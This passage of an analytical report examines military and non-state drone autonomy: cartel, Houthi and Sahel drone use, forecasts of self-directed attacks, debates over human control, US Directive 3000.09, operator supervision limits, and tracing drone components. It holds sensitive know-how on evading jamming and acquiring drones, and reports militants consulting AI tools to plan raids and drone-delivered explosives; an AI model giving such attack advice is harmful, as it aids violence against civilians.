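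| Group | Drones reported | Most likely class | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels | Adapted commercial drones; fibre-optic drones seized in 2026 | Remotely piloted | Type of drone; expert accounts |
| Colombian armed groups | Armed drones, some with thermal cameras for surveillance | Remotely piloted | Expert accounts; no report of recognition software |
| Comando Vermelho, Brazil | Drones that drop explosives or watch police | Remotely piloted | Inferred from the type of attack |
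| JNIM, Sahel | Commercial quadcopters | Remotely piloted | Models that Muresan identifies |
| Islamic State affiliates, West Africa | Drones for scouting and some attacks | Remotely piloted | Inferred from their use; few technical details |
| Houthis, Yemen | Long-range attack drones, some with jet engines | Mostly sent to fixed coordinates; some possibly piloted or assisted | Related Iranian designs; hits on moving ships |

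None of these groups appears to have used a self-directed drone. Confidence in this is fairly high for groups that fly unmodified quadcopters, but lower for the Houthis, because they have a state sponsor and their drones can carry more equipment. Analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine. If one of those drones had selected its own target, it is far from certain that anyone would have recovered and examined it, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia.

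### The fibre-optic drones seized in Sinaloa

Mexican forces seized fibre-optic drones in Sinaloa in October 2026 (Corpi, *Fiber-optic drones seized in Sinaloa raise concerns in Mexico*, 2026), during a fortnight of frequent seizures. On 12 October the government's Security Cabinet announced that troops had taken 48 drones, six landmines and 36 homemade bombs in the state (The Rio Times, *Mexico Seizes 48 Drones in Sinaloa Cartel Heartland*, 2026). The operations took place in Culiacán, Mazatlán and two other municipalities between 9 and 11 October (El Imparcial, *Aseguran 48 drones, explosivos y minas terrestres en Sinaloa*, 2026).

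The next day, the defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, described the drones seized on 4 and 11 October as parts for assembly, according to Tribuna's *La Defensa Nacional alerta por el uso de drones adaptados por cárteles* (2026). The figure of 48 may therefore include kits, and it is unclear how many drones used a cable. Corpi writes that cartels are "deploying" aircraft of this kind, but seized parts are better evidence that a cartel could obtain such drones than that it had used them in an attack.

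Fibre-optic drones worry Mexico because they resist jamming, and the country has spent heavily on electronic defences, including 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border. The pilot still makes every decision through the cable, and can watch the target and call off the attack until the moment of impact. A fibre-optic drone is therefore under closer human control than an older long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates with nobody watching.

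A more advanced drone is therefore not always more autonomous. The Sinaloa seizures may even be slight evidence that cartels are not moving towards self-directed drones. Armies in Ukraine adopted onboard guidance largely because of jamming, and a group that can avoid jamming by controlling its drones through a cable has less need for software that does the pilot's work.

News reports can blur this distinction. El Universal's *Despliegan grupos criminales mayor tecnología aérea* (2026) describes cartels looking for drones with "mayor autonomía" (literally "greater autonomy"), which here means longer flights. In Spanish, the phrase commonly refers to how long a machine can run before it needs fuel or a new battery. A careless translation could turn it into a claim that cartels want autonomous weapons.

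### How skills and equipment spread

The first broad international study of these routes was the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024). The office wrote it with Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones. They consulted governments in 2022 and 2023 and analysed answers from 21 of them. Groups got their drones mainly from commercial sources and mostly flew them unarmed, above all for surveillance. Few of the governments reported seeing non-state groups with armed drones, and artificial intelligence was a worry for the future.

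The finding about commercial sources has held up well, but figures from Latin America and Africa show that the one about armed drones is out of date.

State sponsors have transferred the most capable equipment. The Houthis owe much of their capability to Iran's support, and Hezbollah has used Iranian-supplied drones, including the Shahed-136. Some of this equipment and knowledge has spread to other groups. According to Dass, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen adopted drones in mid-2023 with help from the Houthis, although the two have very different ideologies. ADF Magazine reports that in Somalia, al-Qaeda-linked al-Shabaab and the local Islamic State branch are both working with the Houthis to develop drones.

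**Commercial purchase** is open to far more groups, because anyone can order a drone online. The Islamic State set up front companies and a supply network across Europe, the Middle East and Asia in the 2010s, but a small gang can buy a few quadcopters without either. Ordinary sales also make it harder to trace recovered components to a supplier who knew what they were for.

**Online material** is probably the main way knowledge about drones spreads, though it is the hardest to document in a particular case. Muresan concludes that Islamic State and al-Qaeda networks pass on most of their knowledge through encrypted channels. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) found in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* that open-source knowledge, informal networks and commercial components had helped drones spread in Myanmar, where many groups are fighting the military government.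 However, when two groups use similar tactics, one may have copied the other's videos, or both may have had the same fairly obvious idea.

Former Boko Haram members told Cambridge University researchers that the Nigerian group and its offshoot ISWAP had consulted AI tools since 2023 about planning raids and about weapons, including explosives delivered by drone. Vision of Humanity, which summarises the research, describes AI as making existing tactics more efficient. In these accounts, the fighters used AI for advice, not to fly drones or choose targets.

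**Trainers and experienced fighters** teach skills that are hard to learn from a screen. Dass reports that in late 2024 the Islamic State's central organisation sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach ISWAP fighters to operate drones. Drone specialists from the Lake Chad area later went to the Sahel, and Dass infers that this probably helped the Sahel Province carry out the Niamey attack.

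Claims about fighters returning from Ukraine need the same care. In the summer of 2025, European news outlets reported that "volunteers" from Mexican and Colombian cartels had joined Ukraine's forces to learn drone warfare. Bensman acknowledged in a September 2026 opinion column, *The cartels are learning drone warfare from Ukraine*, that nobody had publicly verified claims that this was still happening. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) treats online learning as established but says only that cartels "may" also be seeking combat experience.

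Later that month, the Washington Post revealed a US government assessment that supports part of the story. Cuarto Poder's *Advierten avance de cárteles en manejo de drones* reports that the newspaper interviewed five US officials and one Mexican official, who said Mexican cartels were using money and coercion to recruit people who had returned from Ukraine, mainly Colombians. Political Wire's *Drug Cartels Are Making Alarming Drone Advances* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that the officials' chief concern was the "continued exploitation" of people with recent experience of that war.

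These are serious allegations from people with access to intelligence, but they are unproven. The summaries name no recruit and describe no attack that one took part in. Cuarto Poder reports that cartels have "tried" to send their own members to Ukraine, while El Universal quotes an official as if some had already gone. One official expected cartels to start using skills from Ukraine "in the coming months", which implies that the officials had seen little of this so far. A Mexican official's claim that one organisation sent people to China to buy drones is also unproven.

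It is better established that Mexican groups have sought help from former Colombian soldiers. InSight Crime reports this but does not link it to Ukraine. A Colombian veteran working for a cartel may therefore have learned about drones in Ukraine, in Colombia's conflict or on the job. The US State Department is working with Ukraine to reduce the transfer of combat skills.

The officials were worried about better pilots, better aircraft and ways around jamming. These accounts of the assessment include nothing about drones that choose their own targets. If the officials are right, veterans of the war in Ukraine will first make cartels better at remote piloting.

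### Will non-state groups adopt self-directed drones?

Brian Fishman, who studied terrorism at West Point and later led Facebook's work against dangerous organisations, predicts in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons "will likely happen within the next few years". His argument begins with freely available AI models, which run on fairly simple devices and which developers cannot monitor once someone has downloaded them. These models are worse than the best commercial ones, but terrorists can often accept a worse weapon.

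Fishman lists three practical problems with a weapon that selects its own targets. It may be imprecise, it may fail and waste resources, and its user may face a backlash for hitting the wrong people. All three generally restrain a state more than a group willing to attack civilians. Software that fails against camouflage and jamming at the front in Ukraine might still cause a disaster in a city where nobody expects an attack.

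The earlier example of recognition errors supports this. Only about 8% of the detector's alarms were correct when 2 of the 1,000 objects in view were valid targets. An army would rightly reject a weapon that inaccurate. But a group that does not care whom it kills would count almost none of those alarms as errors, so the main technical obstacle to trusting the software largely disappears.

There are reasons to discount the forecast somewhat. Fishman declares an interest, having co-founded a company that sells AI safety services. Most of the article dates from late 2024, so its "next few years" may count from then rather than from its publication in March 2026. The forecast also covers semi-autonomous attacks, so a drone that followed a target its pilot had chosen might fulfil it without being self-directed.

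The opposing forecast is that most groups will keep using pilots because pilots are cheap, flexible and good enough. A pilot can recognise a particular rival, notice that a truck belongs to an ally, change the plan and bring the drone home. Some groups also use the video for propaganda, and a drone without a link sends none back. Ginn similarly writes that the war in Ukraine has shown "how effective relatively simple drone systems can be" when fighters adapt quickly and learn from each other.

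Valid targets are also much rarer for a cartel that wants to kill a few rivals, and they are hard to distinguish because they wear ordinary clothes and drive ordinary vehicles. Even very good recognition software would struggle to pick them out by type. A cartel trying to control a town, tax its businesses and avoid killing its own people has strong practical reasons to keep a person choosing the targets.

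Two institutes provide some support for this view. The Lowy Institute argues that Ukraine's most advanced drone tactics take money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* describes the drone threats in Latin America as comparatively unsophisticated and links their rapid spread to cheaper and better commercial models. Neither claim is a prediction that groups will keep using pilots indefinitely. Software is probably the weakest of the four barriers since, as Fishman points out, AI tools now help people with little training write programs.

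The two forecasts can both be right, because Fishman predicts that some self-directed attacks will happen, while the case for pilots concerns what most groups will do. A small cell with no trained pilot and no concern for whom it hits could carry out a self-directed attack while hundreds of other groups kept flying by hand. Large cartels and insurgencies seem likely to keep using pilots over the next few years, and their next step will probably be assisted drones rather than self-directed ones.

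A drone recovered from a non-state group would support the first forecast if it had no pilot link and its software contained target categories, especially if a record showed it locking on by itself. It would be weaker evidence if several groups had assisted drones, or were recruiting programmers as eagerly as they now reportedly recruit pilots. Groups with assisted drones would already have most of the necessary technology.

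The second forecast would gain support if groups under heavy jamming kept turning to cables and better-trained pilots. According to Dass, several terrorist groups in the Sahel already use fibre-optic drones, so this may be happening outside Sinaloa too. The most informative evidence would be a group that had working recognition software and still chose to have a person pick the targets. A lack of reported self-directed attacks would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that none had happened or that nobody had examined the wreckage.

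## What human control means when the operator cannot see or intervene

Before an armed force launches a self-directed drone, engineers decide how it recognises targets, and a commander decides where to send it and for how long. But nobody chooses the particular object it strikes, and there may be no way to stop it. Governments, campaigners and soldiers disagree about whether the decisions made before launch amount to human control.

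### The timeline of human decisions

People who call a drone "under human control" may be referring to any decision from its design to the last second before impact. The table lists these decisions in order. Its entries for remotely piloted drones apply when the link is working.

| Decision | Remotely piloted drone | Assisted drone | Self-directed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers decide what the pilot can see and do | Engineers also decide what the drone does if it loses its target | Engineers also decide what counts as a match |
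| Testing | Testers check the link, the controls and the weapon | Testers also check how well the drone follows a target | Testers also check how often it picks a wrong one |
| Target type | The pilot can change it in flight | The pilot can change it until lock-on | The user normally fixes it before launch |
| Area and time | The pilot can change them in flight | The pilot can change them until lock-on | The user normally fixes them before launch |
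| Launch | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |
| Supervision | The pilot watches until impact | The pilot watches until lock-on, and afterwards if the link holds | A supervisor can watch only while a link holds |
| Approval of the particular target | The pilot chooses it | The pilot chooses it before lock-on | Nobody does |
| Abort | The pilot can break off until just before impact | The pilot can break off while the link holds | A supervisor can break off while a link holds; after that, only software can |

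A drone sent to fixed coordinates is also assisted, but its user approves the location before launch and often nobody watches the flight.

The effect of losing the link depends on the class of drone. A remotely piloted drone will usually crash, miss or fly home, which tends to end the attack. An assisted drone continues towards the target its pilot chose. A self-directed drone can start an attack on something that no one involved has seen.

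The longer a drone flies unobserved, the more can change before it strikes. If an assisted drone locks on 400 metres from a truck, loses its link and flies at 20 metres per second, it is unobserved for 20 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace could cover about 28 metres in that time, enough to reach the truck from across the street. If a self-directed drone searches for half an hour without a link, the same person could walk 2.5 kilometres, and a car driving at 50 km/h could arrive from 25 kilometres away. By then, the commander's knowledge of who was in the area at launch would be nearly useless.

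Human control of a self-directed drone therefore depends much more on decisions made early on. Suppliers can also influence those decisions. In February 2026, Just Security notes, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted to rule out control in name only, such as an operator pressing a button whenever a computer prompts them to. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes named several elements of meaningful control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the technology, the intended result and the surroundings. People must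 be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable for the outcome.

A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks across four square kilometres for half an hour might satisfy some elements of meaningful human control. The drone could be reliable, and the commander could accept responsibility. But the commander's information about the surroundings would soon be out of date, and nobody could intervene without a communications link to the drone. Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether good limits set beforehand can make up for this.

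In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. A drone with no live link could in principle meet both conditions, but present recognition software would struggle to respond to moral reasons because it usually cannot tell who or what is inside a truck.

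The main alternative phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is slightly older. The United States has required this since it issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and must determine that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They do not have to control the weapon manually, and it can then operate autonomously.

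Under the US wording, a commander can exercise all the required judgement before launch. In the tank example, a commander who had studied the area properly could comply without ever seeing the tank. Someone applying Roff and Moyes' elements strictly would want at least a chance to intervene, especially if civilians might enter the area.

The US wording makes sense because one fixed standard would suit some situations badly. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to respond and very few civilians nearby, while a drone crew over a city may have minutes and thousands of people below. But the wording also lets the force using the weapon decide what is appropriate, and neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" sets a clear minimum. Both phrases become useful only when a rule specifies which decisions in the table a person must make, and how late.

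### Reviews under Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Directive 3000.09 partly defines "appropriate" human judgment through requirements for training, testing and review. The *Defense Primer* says operators must be adequately trained in what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must find its controls readily understandable.

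The weapon must also work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator, as an older edition explains. A drone without a link cannot request input, so its only option is to end the attack.

Any change to how the weapon operates, including one caused by machine learning, means testing it again. Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, sees a lasting advantage in algorithms that developers update within a day or a single operation, 24 Канал reported. Testing each update thoroughly would remove much of that advantage, but without those tests, a commander would be relying on results from an earlier version.

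Self-directed attack drones also normally need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering on the panel. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. A drone that only follows a target chosen by its pilot therefore avoids this review, but adding a mode in which it picks its own targets would make the review necessary.

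The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon had earlier said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers, and outsiders could not tell which. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

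The public still learns little about how the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

The pending rewrite of the directive could soon change these duties. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June 2026 to ask what would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

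Two other senators want to put some of the directive's requirements into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would create duties to review and verify autonomous weapons, and would also set a policy of "maximizing autonomy". The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both address the directive, but the House version is less specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the new rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

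### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). The article adds that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. The rule therefore seems to lack a published procedure like the Pentagon's for testing whether a weapon complies.

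Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would prohibit terminal guidance, which Ukrainian drones use widely. A requirement that a person verify the target is much easier to reconcile with Ukrainian practice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

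It is still unclear how late the verification has to come. A pilot who marks a truck 20 seconds before impact has arguably verified it in the final stage, even if the link then drops, but one who approved it from a reconnaissance picture ten minutes earlier probably has not. A limit on how long the target can go unobserved before impact would settle such cases, but it would also force crews to give up some attacks under heavy jamming.

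### How many drones one person can supervise

Even with a perfect link, one person can pay attention to only so many drones. Researchers on human-robot interaction, notably Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a standard estimate called *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with it. The number of robots one person can handle is then:

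fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle six drones (50/10 + 1 = 6). While one drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to the other five.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the operator switches between them instantly. If the operator needs another 5 seconds to understand each new picture, the fan-out falls to 50/15 + 1, or about 4.3, so the operator can handle only four drones. Better software can extend the neglect time by keeping a drone flying safely for an hour, which greatly raises the fan-out, but reviewing a strike may take as long as it did before.

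A coordinated attack is even harder to supervise because the approval requests arrive together. Suppose 18 drones, the number that one person reportedly controlled in European tests, each find a target and need approval within 60 seconds. If each review takes 10 seconds, one operator can review only six targets in that time. Reviewing all 18 would take three operators, or one operator working for three minutes. To review them all within 60 seconds, a single operator could spend only 3.3 seconds on each.

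Designers and commanders decide long before the attack what happens to the other 12. If the drones need approval to strike, they hold fire and the force may lose 12 targets. If they are set to strike unless someone objects, 12 attacks go ahead without anyone looking at them. In either case, an official could say that a human was supervising the swarm.

An operator who reviews six targets in a minute also has no time to keep watching those already approved. If the operator approves one target at second 10 and the drone strikes at second 60, a child could walk into view in the 50 seconds between without the operator noticing, even though the link is working and the picture is on the screen. A second look lasting 5 seconds would raise the time per drone to 15 seconds and cut the number of drones the operator could supervise in that minute from six to four.

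Current public demonstrations are mostly smaller than this. In Auterion's Florida test, one operator struck three targets at once, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Reviewing each target for 10 seconds would take half a minute in total, which is manageable. But Auterion's Lorenz Meier called the model of one pilot for one drone "obsolete", and much of a swarm's commercial appeal is that it raises the number of drones per soldier.

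### Trust in automated suggestions

An operator who has time to review a suggestion may still accept a bad one. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in two experiments, published in 2024, with more than 500 participants in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, then had to remember how one had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer.

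When the robot disagreed, participants changed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. They had seen pictures of civilian victims of drone strikes beforehand and had been urged to take the task seriously, so indifference probably doesn't explain the result.

The task may exaggerate the problem for real operators. Participants were not trained soldiers, and they had good reason to doubt themselves because they relied on a fading memory and could not look again. An operator with live video has more to go on, but one with a few seconds, a blurred picture and a high-confidence label from the software may be in a similar position.

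Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond similarly, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public, and their answers had none of the consequences of a real attack.

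Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop framework was "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. He said everybody is happy if the operator agrees with the AI and is right, but an operator who disagrees and is right changes nothing. His point about pressure is plausible and fits the experiments, but his conclusion goes too far, because a correct refusal can save whoever the drone would have hit. In the US Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, commanders did reject the software's proposals to attack white pickups, although people who know they are in a trial may be unusually careful.

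What drones do by default when a target has not been reviewed can matter more than the operator's vigilance. Suppose half of the 18 proposed targets are wrong, and the operator has time to review six and catches two out of every three wrong ones among them. On average, three of those six are wrong and the operator stops two. If the unreviewed drones hold fire, one wrong strike goes ahead. If they attack, six more do, for a total of seven. Training the operator to catch every error during review would only reduce that total to six.

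### Limits set before launch

When nobody can supervise a drone, its user can still restrict what it may do. A demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 shows how this might work. ALMA, a small drone from BAE Systems Bofors running Scaleout's software, flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it, according to InternetUA. The headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes the drone as relying on "a human-drawn map".

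People had defined the mission, set the limits and pressed the start button, but nobody approved the vehicle as a target, so the drone was self-directed. A pilot stood by with a live connection throughout and never had to intervene. The test therefore didn't show how the drone behaves unobserved, even though Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises the software as working without continuous radio links. One hit on an armoured vehicle at a test range is decent evidence that the drone could select a target, but very weak evidence that a map and a list of target types would protect civilians if the pilot were absent.

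**Limits on area** work best where a commander has good reason to believe that no civilians are present, such as a minefield or a stretch of open sea. The drone's estimate of its position can drift. A margin inside the boundary can compensate for part of the error, but it also puts some targets off limits. Conditions in the area may also change after it is mapped. A road that was empty in the morning may be full of people fleeing by the afternoon.

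**Limits on time** reduce that problem and are probably the most dependable, because a timer works without target recognition. Suppose six civilian vehicles an hour enter the area and the software wrongly flags 2% of them. The chance of at least one false flag is about 6% over half an hour, when three vehicles arrive, and about 22% over two hours, when 12 arrive. These figures assume independent errors and exclude any vehicles already there at launch.

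Limits on target type are only as reliable as the link between an object's appearance and its military use. A tank is a military object wherever it is, although its crew may be trying to surrender. A pickup truck may belong to a soldier or a farmer. A drone restricted to tanks cannot attack most of the vehicles in a modern supply convoy, so its users will face pressure to widen the list.

An **automatic abort** can enforce the other limits by ending the attack when the drone leaves its area or runs out of time. It could also respond to a change in the scene, such as people appearing beside the target, but only if the software detects the change, and detectors can miss nearly everyone in the dark.

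Designers could avoid much of this difficulty by making the drone abort whenever it loses its link. A person could then intervene in every attack, but an enemy could stop any of them by jamming the link. An army that wants a weapon that works under jamming has to accept some unobserved attacks and decide how tightly to limit them.

A test of the limits also covers only the software version tested. Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions buy and regulate equipment as though it stayed much the same, even though a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does. Approval of a drone for finding tanks in open country does not cover using the same airframe to find vans in a town.

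### The case for letting the drone choose

The strongest military argument for autonomy is that it can protect soldiers. A drone that needs no link gets around jamming and can let its crew stay further back or leave sooner. A government that forbids such drones while its enemy uses them puts its own soldiers at greater risk. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human supervision, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

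The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also long argued on humanitarian grounds that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no anger or fear and do not have to shoot first to protect themselves. Supporters can add that an autonomous weapon should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use. If the alternative is shelling a whole tree line, a drone that searches it and hits one tank could kill fewer bystanders, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

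The case for letting a drone choose its own target is especially strong for interceptors, because they usually attack other drones with nobody on board and a delay of a few seconds can let an attack through. Falling wreckage and misidentified aircraft are still dangers, but letting an interceptor choose its target raises far fewer moral problems than sending an autonomous drone after people. UNITED24 Media credits AI-assisted interceptors with nearly 30% of aerial kills and success rates as high as 95%. The 95% figure is for assisted interception, so it does not show that removing the person would improve the results.

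The claim that autonomy improves precision is much less certain for attacks on ground targets. No public data compare self-directed drones with human pilots in similar conditions, and the best available tests of recognition software give little reason to expect better judgement from the drone. Supporters have a stronger case when they say that autonomy keeps crews alive and defeats jamming.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

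Human pilots make terrible mistakes, but the best reply from critics of autonomous drones is that a person can notice something nobody planned for. A pilot can recognize a white flag, a school trip or soldiers carrying a stretcher without a predefined category for it. A drone that matches shapes to a target profile may attack anyway, and its designers cannot list every situation in which it should hold fire.

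Software errors also differ from a single bad decision by an exhausted pilot, because a fault in recognition software can affect every drone that runs it. If an update causes the software to mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles in snow, a force might learn of the fault only after many attacks, since drones without links send back no pictures. Failures could also come from jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, which are ordinary conditions in the war where armies most want these drones. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 recognised these causes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

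Opposing swarms could also escalate a fight faster than commanders can follow. Small Wars Journal compares this to a "flash crash", a sudden stock market collapse that automated trading can cause.

Many critics' main objection would remain even if the software were accurate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines without morality or mortality should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, anyone who kills a person owes them at least a moment in which a human considers whether the killing is justified, and a weapon that fires on a sensor match does not provide that.

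Supporters answer that artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and that mines kill without anyone considering the victim. This weakens the case that autonomous drones are uniquely bad, though a critic could conclude that mines and shelling should be restricted too. The objection is strongest when the target profile describes people, and weaker when the drone attacks an empty radar station, where the remaining worry is that someone might be nearby.

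On some uses, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A drone that searches a small, empty area for tanks for ten minutes seems defensible if it was tested honestly, and it gives soldiers most of the benefit. A drone that searches a city for people seems very hard to justify with present technology. Ukraine's longer-range drones increasingly operate between these cases, for example against supply trucks on a road that civilians also use. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. That could happen gradually, as search areas and durations increase slightly, without any government deciding to permit it.

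### Users who do not want these controls

Every control described so far works only if the user wants it or answers to someone who does. Senior Pentagon officials review weapons for the US armed forces, and Ukraine's ministry can give orders to Ukrainian units, but neither has any authority over a cartel. A criminal group that assembles a drone from commercial parts and free software can skip testing and leave out the map, the timer and the abort.

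A cartel that wants to spare its own people and property may still keep a pilot or restrict where its drones operate, but such limits protect only what the group values. A timer that stops a drone from returning to its launch site does not protect people at a market the group has chosen to attack.

An army that can review only six of 18 targets must either forgo the other 12 attacks or carry them out without review. A group indifferent to civilian deaths can launch all 18 drones without a reviewer and would see the time saved as an advantage.

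## Tracing an attack and assigning responsibility

After a drone attack, investigators may need to establish who launched the drone, whether a state is legally responsible for their actions, and whether a court can convict any of them. It may be obvious that a country's army carried out the attack even if nobody can name the soldier who launched the drone. In other cases, police may catch the person who launched it but never prove that a foreign government was involved. A government can impose sanctions based on an intelligence assessment, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty.

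### What an attack leaves behind

The pilot of a radio-controlled drone transmits during the flight and usually stays within range until the strike. Nearby receivers may pick up the signal and show roughly where it comes from, and police who catch the pilot may find a controller with flight records. A self-directed drone needs no pilot when it strikes, so investigators have to rely more on other evidence.

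| Evidence | After a piloted attack | After a self-directed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | May lead towards the pilot | Possibly none |
| Control equipment | A controller, often with flight records | Perhaps the computer on which somebody prepared the mission |
| Person involved | A pilot, active until the strike | Whoever prepared and launched the drone |
| Wreckage and component records | Type of drone, maker, part of the supply route | The same |
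| Stored images and software | Flight settings and perhaps video | Possibly pictures of the route and a list of target types |
| Launch site and witnesses | Useful, but not the only link to a person | Often the best link to a person |

The tracing problem in the right-hand column predates recognition software. Shahed-type drones fly to stored coordinates, so for years investigators have had no pilot's signal to trace. Recognition software mainly extends the problem to smaller drones and moving targets.

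A self-directed drone may also carry information that a piloted one doesn't need. If it navigates by stored images, they have to cover at least part of its route, so they may show which direction it came from. A list of target types, like the one investigators reported finding in Zaporizhzhia, is evidence of what somebody wanted to hit. Neither shows who loaded it, so this kind of data is more useful for proving intent than identity.

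### How investigators trace components

Much of the public evidence about drone supply comes from Conflict Armament Research, which worked with the UN on its 2024 report about non-state drones. According to the organisation's *Field Work*, its investigators photograph weapons and parts where forces have recovered them, and record the date and location. They occasionally use pictures from social media but do not base investigations on them.

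Analysts then look for inconsistencies and, where it would help, send a "trace request" to the manufacturer or to a government that handled the item. Investigator Damien Spleeters told a US trade committee that the request includes all the markings, photographs and background information the analysts have gathered, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*. If the manufacturer names its customer, they can write to that customer next, and so on until they find where the item left lawful possession. Governments have 28 days to object before Conflict Armament Research publishes a case, and anyone involved can contest it afterwards.

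Many traces fail. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that the organisation received answers to 40% of the 3,087 requests it sent between 2015 and 2019. Seven European states answered more than 95% of the time, so success depends heavily on which country an item passed through. Records were unavailable in 30% of attempted traces, for instance because a company had dissolved or had thrown them away.

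Those figures cover weapons of all kinds. Drone electronics are usually newer than the rifles in the same archive, so their records are less likely to have expired. But the International Tracing Instrument, under which states keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years, applies only to small arms and light weapons. A shop that sells a camera or a small computer may have no comparable duty to keep records.

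### The Houthi Qasef-1

The Qasef-1 is an explosive drone that the Houthis have used in Yemen. In July 2019 they displayed a range of drones they said they had made. Investigators had already examined eight Qasef-1s that United Arab Emirates forces had seized. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes their findings.

Seven of the eight drones were built identically. Serial numbers on their wings and bodies matched handwritten numbers on the parts inside, and some of the numbers were consecutive, which indicated a single production line. The design was virtually identical to that of an Iranian drone, the Ababil-T, and some internal parts matched those in other Iranian-made drones.

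Gyroscope serial numbers also linked the drones. The number on one from an Iranian Ababil-3 recovered in Iraq was within 80 of the number on one from a Qasef-1. The investigator Tim Michetti inferred that both gyroscopes came from the same bulk order, presumably placed from Iran, according to Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body*. One close pair of numbers could be a coincidence, but the whole pattern is hard to explain unless Iran made the drones or controlled the factory that did.

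The eighth drone had a crude frame that Conflict Armament Research suspected the Houthis had built themselves, but its engine and other parts mostly matched those of the other seven. It contained a voltage regulator that none of the others had. The manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, confirmed that the part was genuine and had shipped in October or November 2009. The company had no record of who received it, so the trace ended with that shipment, more than eight years before the drone turned up on Yemen's west coast.

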